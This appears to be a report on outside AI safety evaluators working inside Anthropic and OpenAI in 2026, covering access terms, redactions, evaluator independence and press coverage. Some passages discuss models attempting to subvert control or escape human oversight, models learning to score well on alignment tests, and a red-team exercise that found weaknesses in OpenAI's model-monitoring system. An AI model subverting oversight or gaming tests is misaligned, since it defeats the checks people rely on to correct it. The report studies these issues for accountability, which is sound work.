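Anthropic recently lost its veto over the publication of outside reviews. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under older terms that let the company block the review altogether. Anthropic didn't redact anything, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But the effect of a veto is hard to judge from published reviews, because a blocked review would not be among them.

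Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

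Outside evaluators could learn much more if they could read internal messages and interview staff without the company's approval. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's staff had seen an alert in June and let the test continue. People are more likely to discuss a decision like that in messages than in a formal safety document.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners and points out that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but he concludes that the programme falls short of what Sam Altman promised on 12 September.

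Mowshowitz also quotes an odd rule in Apollo's agreement that bars Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This is weaker than a right to publish the information itself, but it gives reporters a specific question to ask.

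### A conclusion without most of the evidence

The first big test of the Anthropic arrangement came on 5 November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much faster Anthropic was improving its models.

METR's work began on 12 August, two months before Anthropic announced the wider access. It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and included around 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). This looks closest to level 2 on Brundage and colleagues' scale, although METR studied one question rather than the whole company.

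METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though the uncertainty is large. On Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index, scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

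METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them, so readers largely can't judge those conclusions for themselves. The company said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and its report includes a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

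Six weeks earlier, the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that readers may have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should be able to check their scientific judgement. Cotra thought METR's Hugging Face report came fairly close to this standard, since a careful reader could interpret it about as well as the investigators. Anthropic's redactions prevent the November assessment from meeting it.

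Access still let METR learn something that no reporter could have found. In August, Anthropic said in a public report on its own risks that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

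Anthropic's public sentence was defensible but left out the company's own doubt. A reporter covering Anthropic's espionage post could find the more careful wording in the full report, but in this case the fuller document was private.

### How independent are they?

Some critics worry that METR is too close to Anthropic, the company it was checking. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges argues that under the independence rules for accountants, METR would probably have to withdraw. He also thinks that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away its access at any time.

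METR's record is a partial answer, because it has publicly disagreed with Anthropic more than once. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, it agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found that the report did not adequately support this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR again agreed that the risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

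METR doesn't depend on fees from Anthropic either. It announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But it does depend on access, and several developers give it free use of their models. Its published disagreements show that it will criticise the developers it evaluates over evidence and thresholds, but they can't show what it would do if a finding was likely to end its access. Any evaluator without legal powers has the same problem, however honest its staff are.

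Money is a more obvious concern with Accenture, the consulting company that Anthropic named in September as its first embedded evaluator. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code. Anthropic admitted that pooled or government money would be better, but said neither was available yet. A month later it wrote that evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. It isn't obvious that Accenture meets that standard. Brundage and colleagues would forbid payment by the audited company from level 3 up.

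Goodfire's independence is also doubtful. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. He thinks its role resembles contract work for OpenAI. That seems right, since OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for its findings.

### Immature tests, few testers and moving targets

Even an independent evaluator needs a method that works. Cotra thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because nobody has a settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. Developers' claims about this are also too vague to prove or disprove. A good score on an alignment test may only show that the developer's training taught the model to do well on such tests. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence, as scientists do, than check the companies' existing claims.

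Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make precise safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or falsify. Apollo will test four such claims at OpenAI, including the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use.

One clear counterexample would disprove that claim, but it is very hard to confirm. If evaluators read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts and found no attempt, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3% (the 95% upper limit), or 3,000 attempts in a million sessions. Another of the four claims, that training did not give models an incentive to subvert control, is even harder to confirm because evaluators would have to agree on what counts as an incentive. So Cotra's objection still holds, although Apollo's approach would at least show which claims nobody can test yet.

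There are also few people to do the work, and METR is already involved with both companies. Small teams can find real problems. METR's list of publications includes an exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own models, and found several new weaknesses. But when a team that size finds nothing, that is much weaker evidence about a company with thousands of decisions to inspect.

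Adding evaluators would help, but it would also create more places secrets could leak from. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and had later probed METR's systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. Incidents like this give companies a fair reason to be cautious, but they don't justify every restriction on evaluators.

The last difficulty is that a review can be out of date by the time it is published. METR's November review of the August risk report covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July, 113 days earlier. In the meantime, METR had evaluated a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to expire automatically when the model or its safeguards change in an important way.

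Embedded evaluators can partly solve this because they see models during development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this argument using the Hugging Face incident, which began long before there was a finished model to test, so an evaluator who arrived a few weeks before release would have missed it.

### Pledges, laws and standards

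Both companies' programmes are voluntary, and so is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed in September 2026. Anthropic says the accord includes a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

Evaluators are starting work before the industry has agreed what they may see or must report, a gap that Stanciuc pointed out in September. The pledge also seems open to broad interpretation. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its four pilots as fulfilling it, and one is a six-week exercise whose evaluators deny having employee-like access.

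A law could give developers a stronger reason to accept checks. The 2025 version of California's SB 813 proposed that the attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Certified developers would have had some protection in lawsuits over injuries and damage. That would have rewarded companies for seeking certification, but also for finding the most lenient certifier. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms to prevent this kind of shopping around.

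They also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American body that oversees the accountants of listed companies, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. For now, the AI Evaluator Forum has a more modest standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations. Transluce will use it to document the conditions it worked under. If other evaluators did the same, a reporter could compare the conditions of different evaluations without reading the contracts.

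### On release day, weeks later or not at all

The date of an independent statement may matter as much to news coverage as its quality. In the earlier cases, newsrooms rarely went back to an old result unless a company or an evaluator published something new.

| Announcement | When a reporter could expect an independent statement |
| --- | --- |
| A new model | On release day, if an evaluator has tested it beforehand and can publish its own summary |
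| A company's report on its own risks | Two to three months later, judging by METR's reviews of Anthropic's August report |
| Results of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Mid-January 2027 at the earliest from Transluce, and March from Apollo |
| A warning about an unreleased model | Perhaps never, depending on the evaluator's contract |
| Figures on ChatGPT users in distress | Not under OpenAI's current pilots |

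Testing before release is the most useful arrangement for a reporter on deadline. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5.5 this way and published its own summaries. If GPT-4's outside testers had published a similar statement in 2023, the first reporters could have learned about the human help. But testing in the last weeks before release is the shallow kind that Apollo criticises.

If Transluce had been testing Astra under its present contract terms when OpenAI issued its warning about the model in August, it could not have published anything about the results, because the model was still internal. Access to internal models doesn't have to come with this restriction. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR published its conclusions. It said that, except where noted, no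 redacted information had been important to those conclusions.

The distress figures would be no easier to check now than in October 2025, because OpenAI's first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, not on customers' conversations. Brundage and colleagues would include such claims, since their list of risks covers self-harm.

Developers could fix part of the timing problem by giving evaluators a risk report a month before publication, so that a review can be ready the same day. Anthropic would have had to publish its August report later, but reporters could have read METR's doubts about the threshold before covering it.

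### "Audited" in a headline

Coverage of the new arrangements has already lost some precision, as often happens when the press repeats developers' claims. Anthropic called METR's access "employee-like", but Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*, called it "employee-level". The change is small, but an evaluator whose access the developer can withdraw at its discretion is not in an employee's position.

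The day after Anthropic's announcement, Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, told readers of the French site Clubic that the company would not be able to silence its evaluators. The article was right that Anthropic had given up its veto, but three weeks later METR's report appeared without most of its key evidence. EconoTimes handled this better because its first sentence mentioned the power to redact.

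EconoTimes also reported a comment by Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. The point is sensible, but Solaiman wasn't a disinterested outsider, because Anthropic had named Hugging Face in its announcement as one of the organisations it was talking to about becoming an evaluator.

NPR's story on OpenAI is the best of these. It appeared two days after the announcement, compared the programme with Altman's promise, quoted a critic and printed the company's reply. NPR needed no special access because Apollo had published its terms. When evaluators have the right to describe their working conditions, reporters can therefore write better stories months before there are findings to report.

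Newsrooms could easily start repeating the word "audited" without checking what the audit involved. The word is short and reassuring, and it covers everything from three weeks with a public model to years of unrestricted access. If a level 1 auditor finds "no evidence" of a dangerous ability in three weeks, the headline "Independent audit clears AI model" would turn that narrow finding into a broad claim. In the health studies, reporters dropped a caveat about half the time even when the press release included it, and there is little reason to expect them to keep an auditor's caveats more often.

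Companies will also choose which part of a mixed verdict to publicise. "METR agrees that risk is very low" and "METR finds Anthropic's evidence inadequate" would both have been accurate headlines for the May review. A reporter who reads only the company's summary will probably see the first.

Reporters can fix this by replacing the word with a description of the work. A story about the November assessment could say: "METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its AI models about twice as fast as before. METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining the company, which then removed most of the evidence they had found most informative."
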